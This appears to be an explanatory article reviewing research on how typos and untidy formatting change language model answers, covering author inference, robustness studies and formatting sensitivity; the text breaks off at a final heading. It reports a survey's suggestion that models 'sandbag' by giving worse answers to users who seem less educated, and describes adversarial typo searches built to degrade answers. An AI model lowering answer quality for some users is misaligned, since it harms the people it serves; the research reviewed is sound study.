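# Typos, casual register and poor writing in prompts, and their effect on language model answers

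## Why might a badly written prompt get a worse answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a different answer, and sometimes a worse one, when the user's request, called a prompt, is badly written. One user might type, "My father takes warfarin. Can he also take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Another might type, "my dad takes warfrin can he also take ibuprofin for a soar knee". A pharmacist would understand both as the same question and warn both users that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

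The second message differs from the first in several ways at once. It has misspelled drug names, a typo that forms a real word ("soar"), no capitals or punctuation, and a chattier register (level of formality). Researchers usually study this by taking a correctly written prompt (the clean prompt), making a controlled change to its spelling, wording or layout (a perturbation), and comparing the answers. The comparison can show that the answer got worse, but not necessarily why. One possible explanation is that the model can't make out "warfrin". A quite different one is that it can read the message but gives careless answers to careless writers.

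### How a model reads a prompt

Before a model reads a prompt, a separate program usually cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each. Common words usually make one token, while rare and misspelled words tend to break into several. "Knee" would probably stay whole, "warfarin" might become "war", "far" and "in", and "warfrin" might become "war", "fr" and "in" (the exact cuts differ from model to model). One missing letter therefore gives the model a different sequence of numbers, and it can treat the two spellings alike only if it learned in training that they mean the same drug. Plenty of people on the web write "ibuprofin", so that misspelling may do little harm, but a random slip like "ibupeofen" is much rarer and may do more. Such a difference between the text a model trained on and the text it now gets is called a distribution shift.

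*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives a probability to every token that could follow the tokens so far. To produce text, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model. Given the warfarin question, a base model continues the document, perhaps with a reply or with more of the same person's worries. Companies turn base models into chat models by further training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Most people who use a chatbot are using a chat model, but the most developed theory of why typos might matter starts from base models.

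### Author inference

How a document continues depends on who wrote it. A page that opens with careful physics will probably go on with careful physics. Andreas argues that learning to predict the next token therefore pushes a model towards representing the writer. He makes two claims. While predicting, models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Those representations then steer the text that the model goes on to write. (To "infer" an author, in this sense, a model needs only internal numbers that carry information about the writer and that affect its output.)

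He illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict them token by token. He then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article. On articles held back for testing, the classifier identified the author type correctly 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the author type without being given labels, and that representation controlled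 what it wrote.

Real text can have the same structure. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and raising or lowering its activation changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. He also cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories, although none of these prompts contained facts about the test questions.

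All of this supports the mechanism, but none of it involves typos. The encyclopedia's writers differ in what they believe but write equally well, Professor Smith is described explicitly, and the conspiracy prompt is bad in its content rather than its writing. Andreas himself says the experiments show only narrow slices of an author's state that are useful for specific tasks, not a general-purpose model of people.

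Applied to spelling, the argument is that people who misspell also tend to know less or take less care, a model trained on their text learns the association, and a misspelled prompt then leads it to produce the kind of answer such a person would write or receive. Similarly, a buggy file might lead it to write a buggy continuation. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They suggest that a prompt which sounds like a textbook might get a textbook-quality answer, and that questions with typos and poor grammar "might" get a worse one, because human text follows that pattern. They class this as "sandbagging", their word for lower-quality output to users who appear less educated. They are right to hedge, since the experiment they cite told the model explicitly how educated the user was and did not vary the spelling.

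Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has given its customers practical advice based on the same idea. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic's Prompt Engineering Interactive Tutorial*, quotes the company's recommendation to remove typos from prompts because Claude is "more likely to make mistakes when you make mistakes". The tutorial attributes this to Claude's initial training as a text predictor, which amounts to author inference, though it doesn't use that term. The advice is a developer's rule of thumb for 2024 models, and the passage gives no measurements.

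### A formula and an invented example

Suppose that writers come in types. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(answer | type, prompt)

where the sum runs over the types. The first factor is the probability of each type of writer given the prompt. The second is the probability of the answer given both the type and the prompt. As mathematics this is true of any probabilities whatever, so the formula alone proves nothing about language models. Author inference is the further claim that a model computes something roughly like this, and that bad spelling does its damage through the *first* factor, by moving weight towards the types whose text contains more mistakes.

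Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model given a clean prompt assigns a 70% probability to the writer being careful and 30% to the writer being careless. If text from careful writers has the right answer 90% of the time and text from careless writers has it 60% of the time, the model's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

Suppose each typo is three times as likely to come from a careless writer as from a careful one, and counts as independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, every typo then triples the odds of "careless" against "careful". Those odds start at 3 to 7. One typo raises them to 9 to 7, which gives the careless type 56% of the weight and an expected accuracy of about 73%. A second typo makes the odds 27 to 7 and the accuracy 66%. A third makes them 81 to 7 and the accuracy 62%. The first typo lowers accuracy by nearly 8 points, the second by about 7, and the third by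 less than 4. Further typos have little effect because the careless type already has about 92% of the weight, and careless writers are still right 60% of the time.

The steep initial drop depends on the numbers chosen, though. If the model had started with a 95% probability that the writer was careful, the first typo would have lowered accuracy by less than 3 points and the third by about 8, because it takes a few errors to overturn a confident first guess. The prediction of a floor depends less on those numbers. On this theory, accuracy can't fall below that of the worst type of writer, however many typos the prompt contains.

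### Does bad spelling go with worse content?

The example depends on careless spellers being wrong more often. If human text doesn't show that pattern, a model can't learn it, and author inference can't occur.

A model could learn from question-and-answer websites to give sloppy questions poor replies, if sloppy questions attract poor replies there from other people. *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media* (Agichtein, Castillo and colleagues, 2008) studied this kind of site, Yahoo! Answers. Editors from outside the research team graded 6,665 questions and 8,366 question-and-answer pairs. When the question was of high quality, they graded 41% of the answers high and 6% low. When the question was poor, they graded 8% of the answers high and 18% low. Better questions tended to get better answers, but most answers to poor questions (74%) were of medium quality.

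Untidy writing went with lower grades, but spelling was a weaker sign than at least twenty other features. Agichtein and colleagues built a program to predict the editors' grades from a long list of features, and published the twenty most closely associated with the grade. They tried spelling mistakes, which didn't make the top twenty for either questions or answers. The list for questions does include the number of capitalization errors and the density of punctuation in the subject line. They also noticed that questions in the form "how to identify…" tended to be worse than properly formed ones such as "how do I remove…". For answers, length was by far the strongest sign.

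Even this may overstate the link with *accuracy*. The editors graded well-formedness and readability together with usefulness, so an untidy post lost marks for its untidiness, and correctness was just one more element in the grades for answers. Human readers also seem to hold bad spelling against a text whatever it says. In a randomized experiment on online health information, *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) found that misspellings and needless capitals each lowered lay readers' trust. If the editors reacted the same way, their grades would show a correlation between spelling and "quality" even if the well-spelled and badly spelled posts were equally accurate.

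However, it is a reasonable guess that the association between good spelling and accuracy is stronger across a model's whole training text than within Yahoo! Answers. Textbooks and encyclopedias have editors who fix the spelling and check at least some of the facts, while forum posts mostly get neither correction nor checking. The premise of author inference is probably true in direction, but there is little evidence that spelling itself accounts for much of the association.

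### Two other explanations

Under user adaptation, a chat model may adjust its answer to the person it appears to be talking to, as a pharmacist might. The writer of the tidy message gets a paragraph on how anti-inflammatory drugs affect bleeding, and the writer of the other gets "No, that isn't safe, please ask his doctor first." Both answers are right. If the people who rate answers during training like replies pitched at the asker's level, RLHF will teach the model to write that way. This explanation shares the first factor of the formula with author inference, since in both cases the spelling changes the model's estimate of the person. They differ in the second factor. Under author inference the model reproduces the quality of text found around such people, including its mistakes, while under user adaptation it produces what seems to suit them. User adaptation can still do harm, for instance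 if the simpler answer leaves out a safer painkiller that the fuller one mentions.

In a robustness failure, the model processes the altered text less accurately, without estimating anything about the writer. Sometimes the typo removes the intended meaning. If someone types "he can now take aspirin" but meant "not", no reader could tell from that sentence alone, and a wrong answer is the typist's fault. In other cases, such as "warfrin", a human can still understand the word, but the unfamiliar tokens trigger weaker or wrong associations inside the model. Either way, accuracy falls within every type of writer.

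### Telling the explanations apart

**The number of errors.** Author inference predicts a curve that levels off. Under robustness failure the damage has no such floor, because each new typo is another chance to wreck a word that the answer depends on. Suppose that each typo has a 10% chance of ruining the question, and that a ruined question always gets a wrong answer. Starting from the same 81%, accuracy is then 81% × 0.9ⁿ after n typos. Set beside the earlier example, it looks like this:

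| Typos | Author inference | Robustness failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 62% | 59% |
| 4 | 61% | 53% |
| 8 | 60% | 35% |

The columns agree to the nearest percentage point for the first two typos. The 10% was chosen to make them agree, but a real study couldn't rule out a similar coincidence. An experiment that adds one or two typos to each prompt can therefore measure the drop in accuracy but reveal little about its cause. Heavily damaged prompts reveal more. If accuracy falls far below what a careless human would manage, the model is probably failing to read the prompt. User adaptation should level off, as author inference does, once the model's estimate of the reader has settled.

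If typos hurt answers because meaning is lost, only errors in essential words, such as "warfrin", should matter. On either explanation that involves an estimate of the writer, errors in irrelevant words, such as "soar knee", should hurt about as much, because they are just as informative about the writer, and arguably more so, since careful people often misspell drug names. If irrelevant typos do hurt answers, lost meaning can't be the whole explanation. That result wouldn't establish author inference, though, because strange tokens anywhere in a prompt might disturb the processing of the rest.

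Robustness failure should make answers worse, apart from chance, but author inference can also make them better. The abbreviations in a hurried note such as "pt on warf, ibuprofen ok?" suggest a clinician, so a model that infers who wrote the prompt should respond with text at a clinician's level. User adaptation should lead to simpler words, more reassurance and more advice to see a doctor, though the facts may stay the same. A test that scores answers only as right or wrong could miss these changes completely.

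Statements about the writer can help test why typos make an answer worse. If the model treats typos as evidence about the person, starting the misspelled prompt with "I'm a pharmacist, typing this on a bus" should explain them away and the answer should recover. The statement wouldn't restore a garbled word. An experimenter could also keep the spelling perfect and describe the writer as uneducated, which should make the answer worse under both person-based explanations but have no effect on reading. To separate those two explanations, the experimenter could change the reader without changing the writer, for instance by adding that the answer is for a colleague who is a doctor. User adaptation should then produce an answer suited to the colleague, while author inference should still produce one based on the person who typed the prompt.

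**Base models and chat models.** Author inference should be strongest in base models, which are trained only to predict text. RLHF should weaken it, because it mostly rewards a good answer whoever is asking. There is some reason to think that chat training moves models away from reproducing text as they found it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared RLHF models with the base models they came from and found that the RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting text, even the kind they had been trained to imitate. Retraining them on prediction did not bring them back to the base models' level. But a worse predictor can still have learned that bad spelling and bad answers go together, so this result weakens the case for author inference in chat models but does not rule it out. User adaptation should show the opposite pattern, appearing in chat models and hardly at all in base models,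 which have not been trained to serve a user. Robustness failure could occur in both.

One popular check is to run the misspelled prompts through a spelling corrector, ask the questions again, and see whether the scores recover. A recovery doesn't show that the model had been unable to read the words. When the corrector turns "warfrin" back into "warfarin", it removes both the unfamiliar tokens and the sign of a careless writer, so every explanation here predicts the recovery. An informative experiment would remove one and keep the other. The experimenter could correct the spelling and add a note that the user's original message was full of mistakes, which would keep only the sign of a careless writer. Or they could leave the errors in and say that a faulty scanner introduced them, so that only the unfamiliar tokens remain.

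## How much do typing errors lower scores on questions with a right answer?

When one word in ten contains a typo, small and medium-sized models usually lose a few percentage points, and more on maths. Published losses range from zero to more than 25 points. Much of this variation comes from how experimenters chose the errors, where they put them in the prompt, and how they marked the answers.

### How common typos are

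Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected more than 61,000 different prompts from open-source Python programs for *PromptSet* and estimated that about one in eight contains a typo. A spelling checker flagged close to 28,000 apparent errors in the English prompts, many of them names or programming terms. The researchers excluded capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989. Two of them checked 200 of these by hand and judged between 33% and 40% to be real mistakes, which implies roughly 5,600 to 6,800 typos in the whole collection.

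The estimate counts typos rather than prompts, so if some prompts have several, fewer than one in eight contains a typo. But a spelling checker misses errors like "soar" for "sore". The prompts are instructions that programmers wrote into software and probably reread, so messages typed into a chat window may well have more errors.

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an experiment with Claude models, puts the human typo rate at about 3%, without giving a source. The rate seems to be per character. In the post's 24-word sample text, a rate of 2% damages two words, 4% damages three and 16% damages half, so 3% means an error in roughly one word in ten. That is far more than one typo in every eight prompts, perhaps because people correct most of their typos before sending. A test with errors in 10% of words therefore resembles fast, uncorrected typing.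 Many studies test rates of 40% or more, which hardly anyone reaches.

### How researchers add errors

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) distinguishes natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. Hybrid misspellings are real ones that a program takes from a list and inserts into clean text. Most tests of language models use synthetic errors.

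The simplest programs change letters at random, turning "warfarin" into "wakfarin", for example. More realistic ones imitate slips of the finger by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, as in "watfarin". Adversarial programs try many typos on a model and keep the most damaging ones. This measures the worst case, which matters if someone is trying to make a system fail but doesn't represent accidental typos.

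Some of the largest early figures came from adversarial programs. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used them to change only the instruction that tells a model what to do with each question. Finding a damaging instruction took about 100 passes through the test questions on average. The two programs that made spelling-type changes lowered scores by 21% and 17%, averaged over 13 datasets and six models, with standard deviations larger than the averages. These are relative drops, so a 21% drop takes a score of 80 down to about 63. Across all the kinds of attack, which also included synonyms and irrelevant sentences, scores fell by 69% for the open model Vicuna-13B and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had an easier test, though, because attacking it directly was too expensive and the team reused prompts made for ChatGPT.

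Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, added typos to the questions instead. Their algorithm finds the words that most influence the model's output and tries a batch of typos in them. It keeps the typo that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", then repeats the process on the altered question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, one edit lowered the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits lowered it to 19.2%.

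They also tested random typos. Averaged over GSM8K and two other sets of reasoning and exam questions, four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's score by 2.6 points, while four chosen by an algorithm lowered it by 11.9. For the larger Vicuna-33B, the drops were 0.6 and 9.7 points. The results for random typos are the relevant ones for ordinary typing, and those drops are small. GPT-4 held up fairly well even against typos the algorithm had chosen using Mistral-7B. Its score on GSM8K's maths questions fell from 88% to 81% after eight edits.

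### Keyboard errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, ran the most thorough test of ordinary typing errors. They built MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages, and used it to test 18 open models.

MulTypo multiplies the number of words in a text by the chosen error rate to get the number of typos. It favours long words, and letters towards the middle or end of a word, since people slip there more often. For each typo, it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps only letters typed by different hands, because swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. After each typo, it halves the chance of choosing the same word again. It never changes numbers, whether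 written in digits or words, so that a wrong answer can't be due to a changed quantity.

The team asked people whether the typos in sample sentences looked natural. In English, participants judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 when the same kinds of error ignored the keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in every language tested except Arabic.

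Zhao and colleagues tested models from three families, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, each in three sizes and as both a base model and an instruction-tuned one (in effect, a chat model). They put typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in the test questions and left the instructions clean. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, multiple-choice exam questions, school maths and translation.

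With typos in 10% of words, the chat models scored about 4% to 10% lower than they did without typos, averaged over tasks and languages. The table gives each drop in percentage points, calculated from the scores Zhao and colleagues report, followed by the relative drop in brackets.

| Family | Small (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) | Medium (4 to 7 billion) | Large (8 to 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
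| Gemma | 2.4 points (9.9%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) | 2.3 points (3.7%) |
| OLMo | 1.7 points (9.5%) | 2.5 points (7.9%) | 1.7 points (about 4%) |
| Qwen | 1.7 points (5.7%) | 4.0 points (8.2%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models (roughly, those with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) are mildly more robust. This is true of Gemma and OLMo when the loss is measured relative to each model's original score, but not when it is measured in points. The largest Gemma model loses about as many points as the smallest, but they are a smaller share of its much higher starting score. Points are the better measure for a user who wants to know how many extra wrong answers to expect, and by that measure size gave almost no protection. However, a small model that already gets most questions wrong has fewer points to lose, so the comparison may make small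 models look more robust than they are.

Scores fell less in English than in most other languages. At the 10% typo rate, English scores fell by 3.0% for OLMo and 5.6% for Qwen, and rose by 2.0% for Gemma, presumably by chance. Bengali scores fell by 5.9% for OLMo, 17.5% for Qwen and 10.6% for Gemma, and Russian scores fell by 15.8% for OLMo and 11.9% for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to the amount of training text and the familiarity of the script. The overall averages therefore overstate the effect of careless typing in English.

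### Why maths suffers more than inference

In XNLI, a sentence-inference task, the model reads two sentences, such as "The dog slept all afternoon" and "An animal was resting", and has to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen's score hardly changed at the 10% rate, and even OLMo, which trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points at the 70% rate. On maths, Qwen fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest rate, and Gemma's chat models fell from about 48% to 33% with errors in 40% of words.

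Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can often recover the gist of a misspelled sentence, which is enough for a simple classification, but that multi-step reasoning amplifies small misreadings. This is plausible, because a model that misreads "fewer" in the first line of a maths problem will carry the mistake through every later step and get the wrong answer.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, though. XNLI questions have three possible answers, so random guessing gets a third of them right, but it almost never solves a maths problem. Suppose a model scores 80% on both tasks and typos make one question in ten unreadable. Its maths score falls to 72%, but its XNLI score falls only to about 75%, because it guesses a third of the unreadable questions correctly.

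The same effect may explain an odd result in *LANTERN* (2026), a robustness test on small open models. Accuracy fell steadily with more typos on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *LANTERN* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions overshadowing the effect of the typos. In other words, models that mostly guess on GPQA without typos can't do much worse when typos are added.

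### Base models, chat models and unnatural errors

In MulTypo, the chat models scored higher than the base models on clean questions but often lost as many points to typos, or more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not improve robustness. If author inference were at work, typos should hurt base models most, and these results show little sign of that. The comparison is weak evidence about author inference, though, because the base models started lower and so had fewer points to lose.

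Realistic typos did less harm than random ones when Zhao and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma chat model maths problems in four languages. They used three sets of typos: MulTypo's keyboard slips, random letter changes, and misspellings that other researchers had taken from Wikipedia's edit history. With errors in 10% of words, the model scored 53.8% with keyboard slips and 53.3% with the Wikipedia errors, but only 46.9% with random letters. If typos lowered scores mainly because the model was guessing what sort of person wrote the problem, the errors that careless people really make should have done at least as much harm as errors that hardly anyone makes. Distribution shift probably explains the difference, since, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, the model had probably been trained on similar human typos.

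The pattern is less clear when 70% of words contain errors. The model scored 38.8% with keyboard slips but 16.4% with Wikipedia errors, close to the 12.0% it scored with random letters. Some edits in the Wikipedia list replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so at that error rate they may change the question.

### When only the instruction is misspelled

When an instruction is misspelled, the model can often work out the task from the rest of the prompt, but a misspelled question may have lost something that the answer depends on. In *PromptRobust*, where the attacks targeted the instruction, the average drop was about a fifth with three worked examples in the prompt and about a third without them. Zhao and colleagues put typos in the questions, and extra examples did not narrow the gap between scores on the clean and misspelled versions.

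Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the instruction in a translation prompt but left the sentence to translate and the names of the two languages intact. A lightly misspelled instruction looked like "Trranslate ti from German too English", and a heavily misspelled one like "Tranzlate dhiss from German to English". The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 sentences in each of three language pairs, and scored the results automatically against reference translations.

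Translation scores generally fell as the instruction moved further from its clean version. The correlation between the score and the instruction's similarity to the original was 0.49 for realistic misspellings and 0.77 for random letter changes. Correlation measures how consistently the scores fell, not how far. Nearly all the realistic errors changed scores less than switching from one correctly spelled instruction to another did. For one short instruction, the correlation with realistic misspellings was close to zero (−0.01).

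To explain the lower scores, the team read the worst-scoring outputs and a sample from every setting. Each model's translations of a sentence stayed much the same, but the models added text around them, such as the name of the target language, "here is your translation", a copy of the source sentence or a paraphrase of the prompt. At high error levels they also replied more often in the wrong language. The scoring programs compare the whole output with the reference, so a good translation with extra text gets a low score. For five of the six models, typos mostly made the model worse at following the instruction rather than worse at translating. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, added less superfluous text, and its lower scores were more likely to reflect worse translations.

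The models could often translate even when the instructions were unreadable to a human. When "Translate this from" was scrambled into something like "Reaajaky fgo trormm", some outputs were error messages or requests for clarification, but many were valid translations. The language names and the source sentence were apparently enough to identify the task.

If the models had been matching the level of a careless writer, their translations should have become clumsier as the spelling got worse. For most models they didn't, which counts against author inference on this task. But the test is weak because the sentence to translate was well written, and in training text the quality of a translation probably depends much more on the document it comes from than on who requested it. GPT-4o-mini's translations did get worse, as author inference would predict, but a failure to understand the instruction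 might also explain this. Gemini explained its word choices more often as the errors increased, as a teacher might for a learner, which hints at user adaptation.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typos in every second, third or fourth word also generally lowered accuracy on legal questions across three models. The prompt asked for only a multiple-choice answer, but GPT-4.1-nano began several replies with "Likely a typo...". The model evidently noticed the errors, but commenting on them broke the required format. A grading program that expects a bare letter may mark such a reply wrong even if it contains the correct letter.

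### A score that rose with typos

Format changes can also make a model look better. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, while the smaller Claude Haiku's rose by 22%.

They first suspected that harder text made Haiku try harder, as unusual fonts are supposed to do for students, but both models' replies got shorter as the typos increased. Accuracy didn't rise for small models from four other families, and Haiku's accuracy fell on two other benchmarks. The rise therefore appeared only with Haiku on BigCodeBench, which suggested a fault in the measurement.

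The experimenters found from their logs that Haiku's improvement came from how they graded its code. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and their grading program extracted only the last. With more typos in the prompt, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one about 20% of the time, so the program graded code it would previously have skipped. The improvement disappeared once the experimenters counted every block.

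Changing only the grading program raised Haiku's score by 22 points, from 31% to 53%. That is several times the loss that MulTypo's errors caused in any of the chat models at the 10% rate, averaged over tasks. Opus also often wrote several blocks, so its 9% loss may be partly an artefact of grading too. The experimenters recommend telling the model how the grader will extract its answer, though this may encourage it to write for the grader. Reading a sample of the replies, as Schmidtová and colleagues did, is a more direct safeguard. According to the post, the models are mostly robust to typo rates up to the human level of about 3%.

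### Newer and reasoning models

Most of these models are small, or old by 2026 standards. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that typos also lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a reasoning model. Such models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they might be expected to spot typos and correct for them. In 10% of the words, the researchers either replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. The table gives accuracy averaged over GSM8K and three other sets of questions, which cover reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge and the continuation of short texts.

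| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning on and 9.3 with reasoning off. These runs used samples of only 100 questions, compared with 1,000 in the main tests on smaller models, so the gap between the two modes might shrink in a larger test. Still, these results show no sign that reasoning protects a model from typos.

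This is limited evidence about the strongest current systems. GPT-5.4 already has successors, and there seem to be no published typo tests of those or of other companies' leading 2026 models. The best evidence on harder questions comes from Zhao and colleagues. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in each of five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, with the largest drops in Bengali and Russian and smaller drops for larger models.

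Zhu and colleagues report losses several times larger than MulTypo's, partly because their program could change numbers. If it swaps the digits of 48, the problem now contains 84, and a model can't recover the original however carefully it reads or reasons. They took GSM8K problems that four smaller models had solved without typos, and swapped letters or digits in 10% of the words. The models got 77% of the answers wrong when a number had been changed, and 33% when the numbers were intact. A large part of the damage in maths therefore comes from changes to the problem itself and doesn't measure how well a model reads. The 33% is still a serious loss on problems whose numbers were all correct.

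Scores kept falling at higher error rates. With errors in 30% of the words, the average accuracy of the four smaller models dropped from 74% to below 40%. Blind guessing on the same mix of tasks would give about 31%. Most careless writers would do much better than chance on everyday questions, so if author inference were the only cause, accuracy should have levelled off well above this level. At this error rate the models must largely be failing to read the text, although most people could still read a sentence with one wrong letter in every third word.

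## Does untidy formatting lower scores too?

Stray punctuation, missing capitals and extra spaces lower scores, usually by a few percentage points at most. But formatting choices that aren't signs of carelessness, such as using a dash instead of a colon, can change scores just as much.

### Neutral changes as a control

A program that sends a model the text "Question: Can he take ibuprofen?" could just as well send "Question - Can he take ibuprofen?" or put the question on its own line. These changes are neutral, since careful people make them about as often as careless people do. By contrast, "question ;can he,take ibuprofen" looks careless.

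Neutral changes to a prompt, meaning those that don't suggest a careless writer, can serve as a control for careless-looking ones. If a model gives worse answers because it infers that the writer is careless, only the careless-looking changes should lower its scores. If it is merely sensitive to the form of the text, both kinds should affect its answers. When neutral changes lower scores as much as careless-looking changes of the same size, sensitivity to form is enough to explain the loss.

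Even if careless and neutral formatting changes lower scores equally, author inference could still contribute to the loss. For example, a careless change might lower a score by two points because the text is unfamiliar and another two because of author inference, while a neutral but more unfamiliar change lowers it by four points through unfamiliarity alone. A larger loss from careless changes wouldn't prove author inference either, because stray punctuation may be harder to read than a tidy dash.

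The direction of a change in scores matters as well as its size. A neutral formatting change should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, unless the experimenters started from a format that suited the model unusually well. Author inference predicts that careless formatting changes lower scores on average.

### How far neutral formatting moves scores

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), is the best-known study of neutral formatting. They wrote rules that generate formats people might plausibly use. Each format labels the parts of a prompt with words such as "Passage" and "Answer". The rules vary the punctuation after each label, the spaces or line breaks between parts, the capitals in the labels and the numbering of options. The wording of the questions and worked examples stays the same.

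For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and tested them on open models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and on one task the gap for Llama-2-13B reached 76 points. Bigger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the gap. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats per task, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

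The gap between the best and worst of ten formats is larger than the typical effect of a single change. If the ten scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 7.5 points would mean that two formats picked at random differ by a little under 3 points on average. The chat models in MulTypo lost a similar amount (1.7 to 4 points) when 10% of words had typos. But the models and tasks were different, and a change of format can raise a score as well as lower it.

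Some single changes had large effects. On a stereotype classification task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. A prompt without colons looks slightly less careful, if anything, so author inference would predict a drop in accuracy. Capitalizing the labels had no consistent effect. Changing them from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71% on one task, while changing them to capitals raised it from 37% to 44% on another.

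Some of this sensitivity comes from the way models phrase their answers. When Sclar and colleagues graded the text a model wrote, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. That share fell to 11% when they instead checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on the same content in plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), JSON and YAML (both formats that programs use to exchange data). On the exam questions in MMLU, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. GPT-4 Turbo did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON. If one of these layouts suggested a more competent writer, it should presumably have helped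 both models.

They conclude that larger models are less sensitive to layout, but their results only partly support this. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's scores with its best and worst layouts was smaller than GPT-3.5's on five of the seven tests and larger on the other two. The other version of GPT-4 scored 76% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with plain text and 22% with JSON. A drop that large, like Haiku's rise on BigCodeBench, might reflect the form of the answers more than the quality of the code, but that is a guess.

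GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest with plain text on six of the seven tests. The simpler explanation is that markup shows where each part of the prompt begins and ends. Author inference is another possible explanation, since even a neutral layout can carry some information about the writer. Programmers use JSON and Markdown more than other people do, so these layouts could have led the model to answer as if an expert had written the prompt.

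### Newer studies

Formatting still mattered in studies from 2025 and 2026. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) combined seven wordings of a prompt with 24 formats and found no format that worked best for every wording.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. It put the same questions into five kinds of wrapper (the fixed text around a question) and padded the prompts to a fixed number of characters so that length would not explain the results. Some models were much more sensitive to the wrapper than others. As in some of the typo tests, much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the reply.

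Larger models may cope better with awkward formatting in some cases. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. It replaced the begin and end markers in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with an ordinary code block. Scores for models with under 2 billion parameters rose by 0.2 to 6.2 points. The gain shrank as models got larger, and the largest scored lower with the code block.

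Formatting results for the leading models of 2026 seem to be missing, as they are for typos. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still describes sensitivity to prompts as well documented, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

### Stray punctuation in maths problems

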